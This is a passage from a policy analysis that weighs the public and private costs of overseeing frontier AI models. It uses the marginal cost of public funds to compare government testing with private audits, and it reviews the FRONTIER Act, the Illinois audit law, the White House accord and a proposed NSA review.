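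Congress could still fund the office later, and the Commerce Secretary might lend it staff from the existing center, though that would leave the center fewer people to run its tests. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a separate bill, from Obernolte, to write the center into law, and that lawmakers were looking to authorize funding for the center. If both bills passed, Congress could end up funding the center while giving most of the work to the new office.

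As of 1 December 2026, the FRONTIER Act had not passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The reported changes include wider incident reporting and new audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. These changes would give the office more to read, but none of the changes the roundup lists is about money. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January, sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

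### What a small budget costs everyone else

A modest shortage of staff can cause a long queue. In a simple textbook model, files arrive at random, staff deal with them one at a time, and some files take longer than others. If the office can handle s files a month and a files arrive, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(s − a) months. To use invented figures, if the office can handle five files a month and four arrive, a file takes one month on average. If capacity falls by a tenth, to 4.5, the average rises to two months, and at 4.2 it is five months.

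How much a delay matters depends on what has to wait. If a law required the office's approval before a model's release, the cost could be large. In the earlier example of a two-week delay, which rests partly on invented figures, the industry lost about $13 million, more than the American center's yearly allocation. Under the FRONTIER Act, slow licensing would instead postpone oversight, which would save the largest developers money but leave the public with the risk. Those developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client.

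Late rules would hurt developers more directly. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework within a year of enactment, even if the office had not yet issued the minimum requirements for one. A developer could guess at the requirements and then have to rewrite its framework. After a year, large developers also couldn't legally develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement in the form that the Under Secretary prescribes. If the Under Secretary had not prescribed a form, it is unclear how they could comply. Prosecutors would probably be lenient, but the developers' lawyers would still have to plan for the risk of prosecution.

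Vague rules have a similar effect. The test in the FRONTIER Act is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent assessors could easily apply it in opposite ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that the office could write useful guidance in 2,000 hours, and that without it eight companies would each spend 1,000 hours working out what the test means. Skipping the guidance lowers the government's administrative cost (A) by 2,000 hours but raises the companies' compliance cost (C) by 8,000, and the companies may still reach eight different answers.

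Staff turnover can make developers explain the same thing twice, because a new reviewer who doesn't know what a predecessor learned will ask again. An official whose computer system can't open the earlier files will also ask again. The American center's changes of director make repeated requests a realistic worry, although the extra hours would appear only in the developers' accounts.

Missed faults could cost far more than any of this. At $642,000 a year, an additional fully equipped worker would pay for themselves by reducing the annual chance of a $1 billion incident by about one in 1,600. That is a small reduction to achieve if the worker reads the right report and can act on it. But the same calculation could justify almost any budget, because nobody can measure a change in risk that small. Backlogs, unread reports and tests that the office had to turn down are better evidence for more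 staff, because an agency can count them.

### When a larger office costs firms more

An office with a bigger budget may also send developers more requests. Officials spend much less time asking a question than developers spend answering it. If ten new reviewers each asked 50 questions a year, and each question took two hours to write and 20 to answer (figures again invented), the office would spend 1,000 hours and the developers 10,000. The developers' hours don't come out of the office's budget, so its managers have little financial reason to limit them. An office with many inquiries under way can also find it easier to defend next year's budget.

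The objection is serious, but it applies much more to some spending than to other spending. Staff who clear licence applications or write guidance deal with work that exists anyway, and developers gain from having more of them. Staff with broad discretion to open inquiries are more likely to add to C, though an inquiry that finds a dangerous fault may well justify the hours it takes. Legal powers matter as well as headcount. The British institute is large but can't compel a developer to give it a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which models and companies it covers, so a growing office couldn't use them to bring in smaller developers.

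OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American center more money and support, ABC News reported, so at least one developer appears to want a larger public office. This is only weak evidence that growth in the office need not be bad for firms. The center tests models under voluntary arrangements and can't fine anyone, and OpenAI might feel differently about a well-funded office that could.

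## How public finance weighs public against private cost

Taxes or fees pay for a regulator's staff, while a developer pays its own employees and auditors. A government that moves work between the two needs to decide how much weight to give a dollar of administrative cost (A) relative to a dollar of compliance cost (C). Adding A and C together gives them equal weight. Economists usually put more weight on A when taxes pay for it, because a tax discourages some of the activity it falls on, and society loses that activity as well as the money.

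### Why a tax dollar costs more than a dollar

The marginal cost of public funds, or λ, is the cost to society of raising one more dollar through taxes. Bastani (2023) gives a simple example in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds*. A small tax rise would raise one dollar if people kept earning as much as before, but some of them work less, so the treasury collects only 80 cents. People are still about a dollar worse off, because those who work less were nearly indifferent about working the hours they gave up. Giving up those hours makes little difference to them, but the treasury loses all the tax on the pay. People therefore lose $1.25 for each dollar raised, so λ is 1.25.

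People can also respond by hiring an accountant or hiding income. Slemrod and Yitzhaki argue that the kind of response usually makes little difference, because taxpayers will keep reducing their tax until saving the last dollar costs them about a dollar, whether in lost income, professional fees or the risk of a penalty.

Slemrod and Yitzhaki (1996), in *The Costs of Taxation and the Marginal Efficiency Cost of Funds*, brought administrative and compliance costs into the same calculation. Suppose a change in a tax would raise X if nobody responded, but actually raises R. Each dollar left over for public use then costs society

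(γ(X − R) + C + R) / (R − A)

where γ is what taxpayers give up for each dollar of tax they avoid. C is in the numerator because it adds to what taxpayers lose. A is in the denominator because the government has to pay it out of the revenue.

In an invented example, X is $100, R is $80 and γ is 1. If C is $10 and A is $5, each dollar of net revenue costs about $1.47. If the government takes on $5 of the taxpayers' work, C falls to $5, A rises to $10, and the cost rises to $1.50. The same $15 of work costs society more when the government pays for a larger share of it. A tax that cost taxpayers as much in compliance as it raised might conceivably be worth having if other taxes were bad enough, but one that cost the government as much to run as it raised never could be, because it would leave nothing to spend.

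The same difference applies to AI oversight, even though oversight isn't a way of raising revenue. The government needs tax money to pay an official to read a developer's logs, but not when the developer pays an auditor to read them.

### Published values of λ

Bastani reports that practitioners often put λ between 1 and 1.5, although economists have agreed on neither its definition nor its size. For a general rise in income tax, Bastani derives

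λ = 1 / (1 − eτ/(1 − τ))

where τ is the tax rate on an extra dollar of income. The elasticity e is the percentage by which taxable income rises when the share of each extra dollar that people keep rises by 1%. Bastani considers 0.2 a reasonable value of e, based on Swedish, Danish and Finnish tax reforms. With a tax rate of 50%, that makes λ 1.25. At a rate of 30%, the same elasticity would make it only 1.09.

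Even the 1.25 depends on how one reads the studies. A tax rise makes work less rewarding, but it also makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to work more. Some estimates of e include this income effect and others leave it out. Researchers have measured the effect by studying lottery winners, who get richer without any change in their wages. If the 0.2 leaves it out, adjusting for it using Swedish lottery results would lower e to about 0.1 and λ to 1.11. Results from American winners imply a much larger effect, which would bring e close to zero and λ close to 1. But λ could be higher in the long run, because people may take years to change careers or study plans in response to a tax, and most studies don't follow them for that long.

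Older estimates tend to be higher. *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds* (Johansson and Kriström, 2025) reports economist William Vickrey's 1950s estimate that covering the New York subway's deficit from city taxes would cost $1.30 per dollar. *The Optimal Size of Public Spending and the Distortionary Cost of Taxation* (Ng, 2000) cites a 1997 estimate by Martin Feldstein, far outside the usual range, that an extra dollar of government spending costs $2.65.

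Governments have chosen different values too. For nearly two decades the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to add 25 cents per dollar, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato's estimates for the 2010 health care law work out to roughly 15 to 50 cents per dollar. The Dutch government adds nothing, which is equivalent to a λ of 1.

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. The American 25 cents is a marginal excess burden, which economists calculate as if the government compensated taxpayers for being made poorer. It equals λ − 1 only when there are no income effects. Economists who use different measures may therefore seem to disagree about how people behave when only their definitions differ.

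OMB's *Circular No. A-94* (2023), which replaced the 1992 version, still had a section on the marginal cost of public funds. But the circular covers spending programmes and leaves the analysis of regulations to separate guidance. An agency could therefore consider λ when it requests money to hire testers but overlook it when it writes a rule requiring developers to hire auditors, even if the two are alternative ways of doing the same job.

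A government may fund a small oversight budget by cutting other programmes instead of raising taxes. NIST's budget request, for example, paired an increase for the American testing center with cuts to other programmes. The public then gives up whatever the cut programmes would have achieved. Bastani's framework allows for this, and the resulting λ can be far from 1.25. In one of Bastani's examples, people value a project at $2, and it costs the government $1 but later brings in 50 cents of extra tax. The project gives people $4 of benefit for each dollar of net cost, so a government that cut it to fund AI testing would in effect face a λ of 4. If the government cut a useless programme instead, λ would be near zero.

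### The formula

Let F be the fees that a regulator collects from developers. Taxpayers have to cover A − F, and each dollar of that costs society λ. Developers pay C + F. If a dollar of private money has a weight of 1, then

social cost = λ(A − F) + (C + F)

Without fees, the social cost is λA + C. If fees cover the regulator's whole cost, F equals A and the social cost is A + C, so administrative and compliance costs count equally.

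The same formula can be written as λA + C − (λ − 1)F. Because a fee is a transfer, it lowers the social cost only by replacing a tax. This saves λ − 1 dollars for each dollar collected, or 30 cents when λ is 1.3.

The formula compares only costs, so it can rank two regimes only if they protect the public equally well. OMB calls this cost-effectiveness analysis and accepts it when the alternatives have the same benefits. If one regime would catch more dangerous faults, the analyst must also put a value on that difference.

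### Two designs compared

This example compares two designs for the same checks, using invented costs. In design 1, public testing, a government institute does most of the work, so A is $10 million and C is $4 million. In design 2, private audits, developers must hire auditors and a small office supervises them, so A is $2 million and C is $13 million.

If taxes pay for A and λ is 1.3, public testing costs society $17.0 million (1.3 × 10 + 4) and private audits cost $15.6 million (1.3 × 2 + 13). Private audits cost society less even though they use more resources, $15 million compared with $14 million for public testing. If fees pay for A, λ doesn't apply, and public testing costs society less, at $14 million compared with $15 million for private audits.

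Private audits replace $8 million of public work with $9 million of private work. Under tax funding, that is a good exchange only if λ is above the break-even point of 9/8, or 1.125. The published values of λ fall on both sides of that point.

| λ | Where the value comes from | Design 1: public testing, $m | Design 2: private audits, $m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Dutch government practice | 14.0 | 15.0 |
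| 1.11 | Elasticity of 0.1, 50% tax rate | 15.1 | 15.2 |
| 1.25 | Elasticity of 0.2, 50% tax rate | 16.5 | 15.5 |
| 1.30 | Vickrey's estimate for New York | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| 1.50 | Top of the usual range | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| 2.65 | Feldstein's estimate | 30.5 | 18.3 |

Because the two designs cost nearly the same, the choice between them could depend on evidence about how much lottery winners work, which is an uncomfortable basis for AI policy. If private audits raised C to $20 million instead of $13 million, they would replace $8 million of public work with $16 million of private work. They would then be justified only if λ were above 2, and of the values in the table only Feldstein's is that high.

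Fees may also cover only part of the regulator's cost. If they cover a share s, each dollar of A has an average weight of λ − s(λ − 1). At a λ of 1.3, that weight falls to the break-even value of 1.125 when fees cover about 58% of the cost. Private audits are preferable below that share, and public testing is preferable above it. A legislature that changes how it funds a regulator may therefore need to reconsider how much of the work the regulator should do.

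The cost estimates are often less certain than λ. The hypothetical 5,000-hour audit discussed earlier costs more than twice as much at the higher hourly rate as at the lower one. An error of that size in C would matter much more than choosing a λ of 1.2 instead of 1.3.

### When developers deduct the cost

So far, a dollar a developer spends has had a weight of 1, but a profitable company can normally deduct compliance costs and fees from its taxable profit. If the tax rate on profits is t, spending a dollar cuts the company's tax bill by t, and the company bears only 1 − t. The government must raise the missing t from somebody else, at a cost of λt. The full cost of the dollar is therefore (1 − t) + λt, or 1 + t(λ − 1).

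Taxpayers bear part of the cost of private work, so private money also carries a weight above 1. With an assumed tax rate of 25% and a λ of 1.3, that weight is 1.075. Under tax funding, public testing then costs $17.3 million and private audits cost about $16.6 million. This reduces the advantage of private audits by about half, from $1.4 million to $0.7 million, and raises the break-even λ from 1.125 to about 1.17.

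Because the developer also deducts the fee, each dollar of fees saves (1 − t)(λ − 1), or 22.5 cents instead of 30. With full cost recovery, the weight of 1.075 applies to all costs, so both totals rise by 7.5% and public testing still costs less.

A loss-making developer has no tax bill to reduce, but many tax systems let a company carry its losses forward and deduct them once it makes a profit. If that happened after five years, the deduction of 25 cents would be worth about 20 cents today at a discount rate of 5% a year, and the weight would be about 1.06. If the company never made a profit, the weight would be 1. The weight is lower because taxpayers bear less of the cost and the developer bears more. A small, loss-making company could find the same audit much harder to afford than a profitable rival would, even though the formula gives the audit's cost a slightly lower weight.

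### Whose money it is

Using a weight of 1 also means assuming that a dollar matters equally whoever loses it, but governments often act as if it matters more for some people than for others. Bastani gives an American example in which raising a dollar from the highest earners costs them $1.85, while spending a dollar on tax credits for low-income working families benefits them by $1.15. A government should make that exchange only if it values $1.15 for the low-income families more than $1.85 for the high earners.

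The same reasoning applies to compliance costs, which people eventually bear as customers, workers or investors. Let ω be the weight on a dollar of private money, leaving tax deductions aside. The social cost becomes λ(A − F) + ω(C + F). If wealthy investors bear most of C, a government that cares about inequality might set ω at 0.8. Under tax funding, private audits would then have the lower social cost at any λ above 0.9. If higher prices spread the cost across ordinary customers, ω would be close to 1. Under full cost recovery, public testing again has the lower social cost, because ω multiplies the total cost of each option.

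Some of a developer's costs may fall on foreign owners and customers, and the analyst has to decide whether to count them. OMB's circular says that analyses should in many circumstances focus on US citizens and residents, and in others should also include effects on foreigners abroad. Suppose foreigners bear 40% of a developer's costs and the analyst leaves out that share, so that ω is 0.6. At a λ of 1.3 and with tax funding, public testing costs the country $15.4 million and private audits cost it $10.4 million. The audits take as many hours as before, but foreigners pay for more of them.

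A US state could discount C much more heavily, because most of a frontier developer's owners and customers probably live outside any one state. An Illinois official who counted only residents could ignore nearly all of C, and would then favour almost any rule that saved the state money. If every state did the same, developers might face overlapping audits whose full cost no government had considered.

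Leaving out costs to foreigners is also hard to defend when the benefits cross borders. A check that prevents a large cyberattack may protect people in many countries. An analyst who counts that protection worldwide should count the costs worldwide too, or the regime will look better than it is.

### The case for setting λ at 1

Some economists reject the extra weight on public spending. If they are right, public testing is the better option in the example, however the government pays for it.

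Kaplow (1996), in *The Optimal Supply of Public Goods and the Distortionary Cost of Taxation*, argues that a government can finance a public good without any additional distortion by adjusting the income tax. Kaplow (2003), in *Public Goods and the Distribution of Income*, explains how. The government works out how much people at each level of income would be willing to pay for the good and raises the tax at that level by exactly that amount, which leaves everyone as well off as before. Someone who earned more would pay more tax but get equally more value from the good, so the reward for work doesn't change and people work as much as they did. If the tax brings in more than the good costs, the government can return the surplus and make everyone better off. The good is therefore worth having whenever its benefits exceed its costs, with no need for λ.

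Kaplow thinks the analysis largely applies to regulation too. In the example, moving from private audits to public testing costs the treasury $8 million and saves developers $9 million. Suppose lower prices and higher profits pass the saving on to the public. The government could raise taxes at each income level by the amount people at that level gained, collect $9 million, cover the $8 million cost and have $1 million left. Nobody would have less reason to work, whatever value of λ economists estimate for an ordinary tax rise.

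The argument needs strong assumptions. How people value the good relative to other things they buy must not depend on how much they work, and people with the same income must value it alike. Jacobs (2018), in *The marginal cost of public funds is one at the optimal tax system*, objects that tastes differ and that governments generally don't make such adjustments. In practice, that objection seems decisive for AI oversight, since no legislature will adjust its income tax for a $10 million testing office.

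In *A Note on the Optimal Supply of Public Goods and the Distortionary Cost of Taxation*, Kaplow (1998) answers that other ways of paying differ only in how they redistribute income. He argues that a government which departs from the ideal adjustment gets a different distribution of income along with any extra distortion, so an analyst who counts the distortion should count the redistribution too. That is fair, but the analyst then has to make a value judgement about the redistribution and has no reason to assume that it cancels out the distortion.

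Browning and Liu (1998) reply in *The Optimal Supply of Public Goods and the Distortionary Cost of Taxation* that the income tax still distorts in exactly the cases Kaplow describes. They show that taxpayers would be better off, and would want more of the public good, if the government financed it with a lump-sum tax, which takes the same amount however much a person earns. The two sides seem to disagree because Kaplow compares people's incentives before and after the project, while Browning and Liu compare the income tax with a better tax the government could have used.

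Jacobs reaches a λ of 1 by another route. A government can usually raise money without making extra work less rewarding, for example by trimming a tax credit that everyone receives. It taxes income instead because that takes more from the rich. If it has set its taxes as well as it can by its own values, then at the margin the benefit of redistribution exactly offsets the harm from discouraged work. In simplified form,

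λ = (1 − g) / (1 − b)

where b is the harm from discouraged work and g the benefit of redistribution, both per dollar. If both are 0.2, λ is 1. If redistribution has no value, λ is 1.25. If g is 0.3, society wants more redistribution than it has, and λ falls to about 0.88.

Jacobs concludes that instruments that raise revenue are then no better than regulation that raises none. In the two-design example, F drops out of the formula when λ is 1, so fees save nothing. In 2017 the Dutch finance minister decided against correcting for tax distortions in official cost–benefit guidelines, on the advice of a working group that included Jacobs, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam.

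Critics question the definition and the assumption that taxes are well set. Johansson and Kriström object that Jacobs converts benefits into money at one rate and costs at another, and show that using the same rate for both leads back to ordinary cost–benefit analysis. Bastani notes that other researchers have not adopted the definition. In *Efficiency without Apology*, Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) challenge another article's claim that desirable redistribution offsets the burden of taxation, and warn that the claim may encourage inefficient policies.

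Jacobs accepts that λ can be above or below 1 when taxes are not optimal, but argues that estimating the value of redistribution requires political judgements that analysts should avoid. Assuming a λ of 1 also involves the political judgement that the present tax system redistributes the right amount. Real tax codes result from bargaining and old compromises, so they are unlikely to be optimal by anyone's standard.

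Usher (2006), in *Should the Samuelson Rule Be Modified to Account for the Marginal Cost of Public Funds?*, argues that the economists are partly addressing different questions and that each is right in some circumstances. Usher separates the cost of raising money, which is the same for every project, from a project's own effect on tax revenue. A better road may increase revenue by raising incomes, while a new park may reduce it by leading people to work less. AI oversight could increase revenue by preventing an attack that would have shut down businesses, or reduce it by delaying a model that would have made them more productive. Usher would have the finance ministry set one λ for the whole government and each department estimate the revenue effects of its own projects.

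That division of labour suits AI oversight. An agency that tests models has no special knowledge of how people respond to income tax, and it would have an incentive to choose a low λ, which makes its own budget look cheaper. The agency could use the finance ministry's figure and also show the result at a λ of 1. If the ranking changes, as it does in the example, decision-makers should know that the ranking depends on a disputed number.

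### Fees and compliance costs can distort too

The basic formula assumes that fees discourage nothing, which can't be quite right. If each dollar of fees causes δ dollars of additional harm, by raising prices or keeping companies out of the market, then replacing taxes with fees helps only when δ is less than λ − 1. Vickrey compared taxes and subway fares in this way. Taxes would cost 130 cents per dollar raised, while suitable fares above the cost of carrying a passenger would cause losses of less than 30 cents per dollar raised, so fares were the better source of money.

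A fee on AI developers could be worse than that. Suppose δ is 0.4, an invented figure, and compliance costs cause no such harm. With full cost recovery, public testing costs $18.0 million and private audits cost $15.8 million. Both totals are higher than under tax funding, and private audits are again cheaper.

Bastani doubts that governments should finance public spending with taxes on single products, because such taxes distort what people buy. The exception is a product that harms others, such as alcohol or fuel that emits carbon dioxide, where the tax is partly meant to discourage purchases. Frontier models might qualify if they put outsiders at risk. But a fee based on revenue would be the same for a safe model and a dangerous one with equal sales, so it would correct for that risk only crudely. The form of the fee also affects δ. A fixed annual charge gives an established developer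 no reason to sell less, but it might deter a newcomer.

Compliance costs can do similar harm. If developers pass C on to customers, everyone's wages buy slightly less, which makes work slightly less rewarding, as a tax rise does. Bastani notes that taxes on consumption and income are equivalent under certain assumptions. If compliance costs worked exactly like a general consumption tax, each dollar of C would carry the same weight λ as a dollar of A. The social cost would be λ(A + C), and public testing would have the lower social cost under tax funding too.

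Johansson and Kriström ask why an analyst should apply λ at all to a cost outside the government's budget. The best answer is that such a cost deserves extra weight only to the extent that it reduces tax revenue, through deductions or by discouraging work. For frontier AI, the effect on work is probably partial, because investors may bear some of the cost and AI services are only one of many things people buy. The right weight on C is therefore probably between 1 and λ, which narrows the gap between the two kinds of cost. This is a more practical reason for weighting them almost equally than the claim that taxes are optimal, because it doesn't assume that the tax system is well designed.

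### Costs that no budget shows

Even a correct formula won't help if officials leave C out of it. Compliance costs are easy to miss because they never pass through a government budget. The economist Cedric Sandford called his 1973 book *The Hidden Costs of Taxation*, and Slemrod and Yitzhaki cite his estimates of compliance costs in several countries.

If public testing is funded by taxes and λ is 1.3, it is worth making developers do up to $1.30 of work to save the government $1. Officials who give private costs half their proper weight will accept up to $2.60 of work for the same saving. Officials who ignore private costs entirely will choose private audits over public testing however much the audits cost firms. A λ above 1 is a reason to move some work to firms, but officials who were never going to count firms' costs can also use it as an excuse.

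λ is also too small to make compliance costs unimportant. In the American tax figures given earlier, multiplying the government's 0.6 cents per dollar by 1.3 raises it to only about 0.8 cents, far below the taxpayers' 10 cents. Programmes should be judged by their costs to society and not only to the federal government, as OMB's circular states. An oversight agency could apply this principle by publishing its estimate of C beside its budget request.

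Officials may be less likely to neglect C for frontier AI than for taxes. Millions of taxpayers each lose a few hours and have little reason to organize, whereas a handful of rich developers can hire lobbyists and produce their own cost estimates. Those estimates may well be too high, and officials could then give C too much weight, particularly if nobody argues as hard for the taxpayers who fund the regulator.

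Moving work to private firms can also save resources. Slemrod and Yitzhaki give the example of employers, who already know what they pay their staff and can pass the figures to the tax authority more cheaply than officials could collect them. The authority then has to check the employers as well as the taxpayers, so the saving isn't guaranteed. A frontier developer likewise already holds its test logs and access records. If it can prepare them for $1 million and officials would need $3 million to reconstruct them, the developer should do the work at any plausible λ, provided that checking them costs less than the $2 million difference.

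## Who should do the work

A developer can usually gather evidence about its own model more cheaply than anyone else, but it also gains the most from a favourable result. Every oversight regime must decide how much checking to leave to the developer and how much to pay someone else to do or repeat. The developer can report on itself, hire an auditor it chooses, or hire one that the government licenses and supervises. Or the government can test the models itself.

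### Four divisions of labour

Self-reporting costs the least. The government needs only a few people to receive the reports, and the developer pays for little beyond the work it would have done anyway. But outsiders can't tell whether the developer left out a bad result. Penalties for false statements help only if someone can discover the falsehood, which may take a whistleblower or an accident.

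If the developer has to hire an auditor, its compliance cost (C) rises to cover the auditor's hours and the time its own staff spend answering questions, while administrative cost (A) hardly changes. If the auditor is competent and independent, the result should be more reliable, but officials who receive only a summary have little way of knowing whether it is.

Licensing auditors raises administrative costs, because officials have to examine applicants, read reports and sometimes repeat the auditors' work. It probably raises compliance costs too, since auditors will charge for meeting the licence conditions. How much reliability licensing adds depends on the supervision, because auditors have little to fear if officials would never revoke a licence.

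Government testing has the highest administrative costs and lower compliance costs, although the developer's engineers still have to provide access and answer questions. Government testers have no client to please, and they can hold security clearances. They can still miss problems if they lack staff, or keep quiet about them under political pressure.

The table gives invented figures for each option. The last two rows reuse the costs from the earlier comparison of private audits and public testing. The two right-hand columns add the expected loss from faults the check misses, assuming a missed fault costs society $1 billion.

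| Who does the work | A, $m | C, $m | Chance of catching a serious fault | Total if a fault arises one year in 20, $m | Total if one year in 200, $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports on itself | 0.5 | 3 | 40% | 33.5 | 6.5 |
| Auditor of the developer's choice | 0.5 | 10 | 60% | 30.5 | 12.5 |
| Licensed, supervised auditor | 2 | 13 | 75% | 27.5 | 16.3 |
| Government tests | 10 | 4 | 80% | 24.0 | 15.0 |

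Government testing is the cheapest option if serious faults are common, and self-reporting is the cheapest if they are rare. The switch happens at about a 2.6% chance of a fault per year. Giving public money a weight of 1.3 doesn't change the cheapest option in either column. Nobody knows the chance of a fault or how many faults each kind of check would catch, so governments have to look for indirect evidence.

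### What other industries do

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for that evidence in nine established regimes. These cover aircraft certification, radio equipment, medical software, company accounts, securities ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. All are American except the rules for online platforms, which are European.

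For each regime, they recorded who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They then rated the industry low, medium or high on several factors. Four of these make up what they call criticality: possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information involved. They based the ratings on rough proxies, such as how many of the relevant international standards were unfinished, which they used for uncertainty about the risk.

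Public bodies tended to do more of the work where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in all three stages of an audit. In audits of radio equipment security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials judge only the auditors.

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step logic:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
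2. Ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them most efficiently. This matters more when criticality is low or there are many audits to do.
3. Choose the auditors whose strengths fit the answers.

Each part of criticality favours public auditors for a different reason. When a failure would mostly hurt outsiders, neither the developer nor its auditor bears the full harm of a careless check. When a risk is poorly understood, there is no agreed procedure to compare a private auditor's work against. When verification is expensive, an auditor can save a lot of money by doing less, and few people could tell. Secret information, such as a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model, is safer when fewer people have it, preferably people with security clearances.

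A high volume of audits favors private firms, because they can take on staff as orders arrive, while public bodies hire slowly and can't easily expand for a busy year. For example, there are far too many kinds of radio equipment for officials to test each one. But there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so the number of audits might be small enough for a public body to manage.

Stein and colleagues recommend dividing frontier AI audits by type. Private auditors under public oversight could check governance, most security arrangements and benchmark scores, which need only ordinary access to the model. Public bodies would take part directly in tests that involve critical risks, sensitive information or access to the model's inner workings.

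That division is sensible, but the nine cases support it only loosely. Stein and colleagues recorded who does the work but didn't measure whether the audits succeed, and they acknowledge that history and politics also shaped these regimes. Their scores don't settle where AI belongs, either. Securities ratings average 1.5 across all the factors on a scale from 1 to 3, and nuclear cybersecurity averages about 2.7. Frontier AI could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.9, depending on how dangerous one thinks it is. Someone who doubts the catastrophic risks could use the same method to argue for private auditors.

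Stein and colleagues' staffing estimate is shakier still, because it scales with revenue, and higher sales don't make a model take longer to test. They count about 1,800 US officials working on aviation audits and 40 on nuclear cybersecurity, then scale those numbers to an AI industry with revenue of $25 billion a year. That gives 600 to 900 officials for a regime like aviation's and 1,250 to 2,000 for one like nuclear cybersecurity. They conclude that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds. But Anthropic's revenue alone is now about $67 billion a year, based on its latest quarter, so the same method would require at least 1,600 officials for that one company under a regime like aviation's. Stein and colleagues call the estimate a simplistic first attempt, and a count of models and tests would be a better starting point.

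### A market in regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a larger role for private firms. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Unlike ordinary auditors, who check companies against rules set by others, these regulators would also develop the rules and the technology for checking compliance. They would compete for clients by finding cheaper or less disruptive methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to deliver the outcomes.

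The proposal is attractive because a government may find it easier to specify the outcomes it wants than to keep up with the methods for achieving them. Competition could also reduce C. But private regulators could compete by being lenient, so the government has to be able to measure the outcomes.

Judging regulators by their clients' safety records is very hard for catastrophic risk. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another's have a 2% chance. The first group has about a 95% chance of getting through five years without a disaster, and the second has about a 90% chance. The government would therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record about which regulator was better. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. A market for regulators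 is more promising for frequent, measurable harms, such as fraud committed with AI tools.

### The current designs

Illinois lets developers choose their auditors. Its law takes effect in January 2027, and the yearly audits start a year later. According to Mondaq, auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. The state doesn't appear to license them, which keeps administrative costs (A) low but leaves unclear who decides whether an auditor has enough expertise.

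The penalties may also be too small. The hypothetical 5,000-hour audit discussed earlier costs between $740,000 and nearly $2 million, while the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so a developer could find it cheaper to skip the first audit and pay the fine. The publicity would make that a foolish decision for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which means the law relies on reputation as much as on fines.

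The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, would combine two kinds of private checking. The yearly compliance auditor would not need a licence, but the independent verification organization (IVO) that assesses the largest developers would. The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the wording first. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it will fix, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether that is enough.

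If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, an IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days. It must refer any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, and must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified are found to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. These rules give IVOs strong incentives to be careful, but only if officials can recognize a bad assessment.

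The bill is still in committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Representative Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and that the original version would replace the Illinois law with federal rules. On 19 November, Representative Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten days later, she had not released the full text. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, as Lau and colleagues note, so her version probably has a better chance than the original.

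The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

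Under the first deadlines, set on 3 December, each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. It also isn't entirely clear what that work is. Under the accord, auditors are to assess whether a company's controls function, but the December statement, as quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, describes an auditor "to monitor model safety". Continuous monitoring would take far more hours than an occasional review of controls.

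The Cato Institute welcomes companies' freedom to choose auditors who have no government licence, because it avoids the usual problems of licensing. It suggests the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public promise. But it also asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", as the accord requires, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. The government has saved the cost of a licensing office by leaving those questions open, but companies may have to pay lawyers for advice on how they will be settled.

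Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to do the testing. The American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release and after substantial modifications. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations to release a model. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill is before two House committees. It would go well beyond Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary government access and ruled out mandatory licensing.

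| Design | Who does the checking | Government's part | How often | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Auditor the developer chooses | Receives a redacted report | Yearly | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
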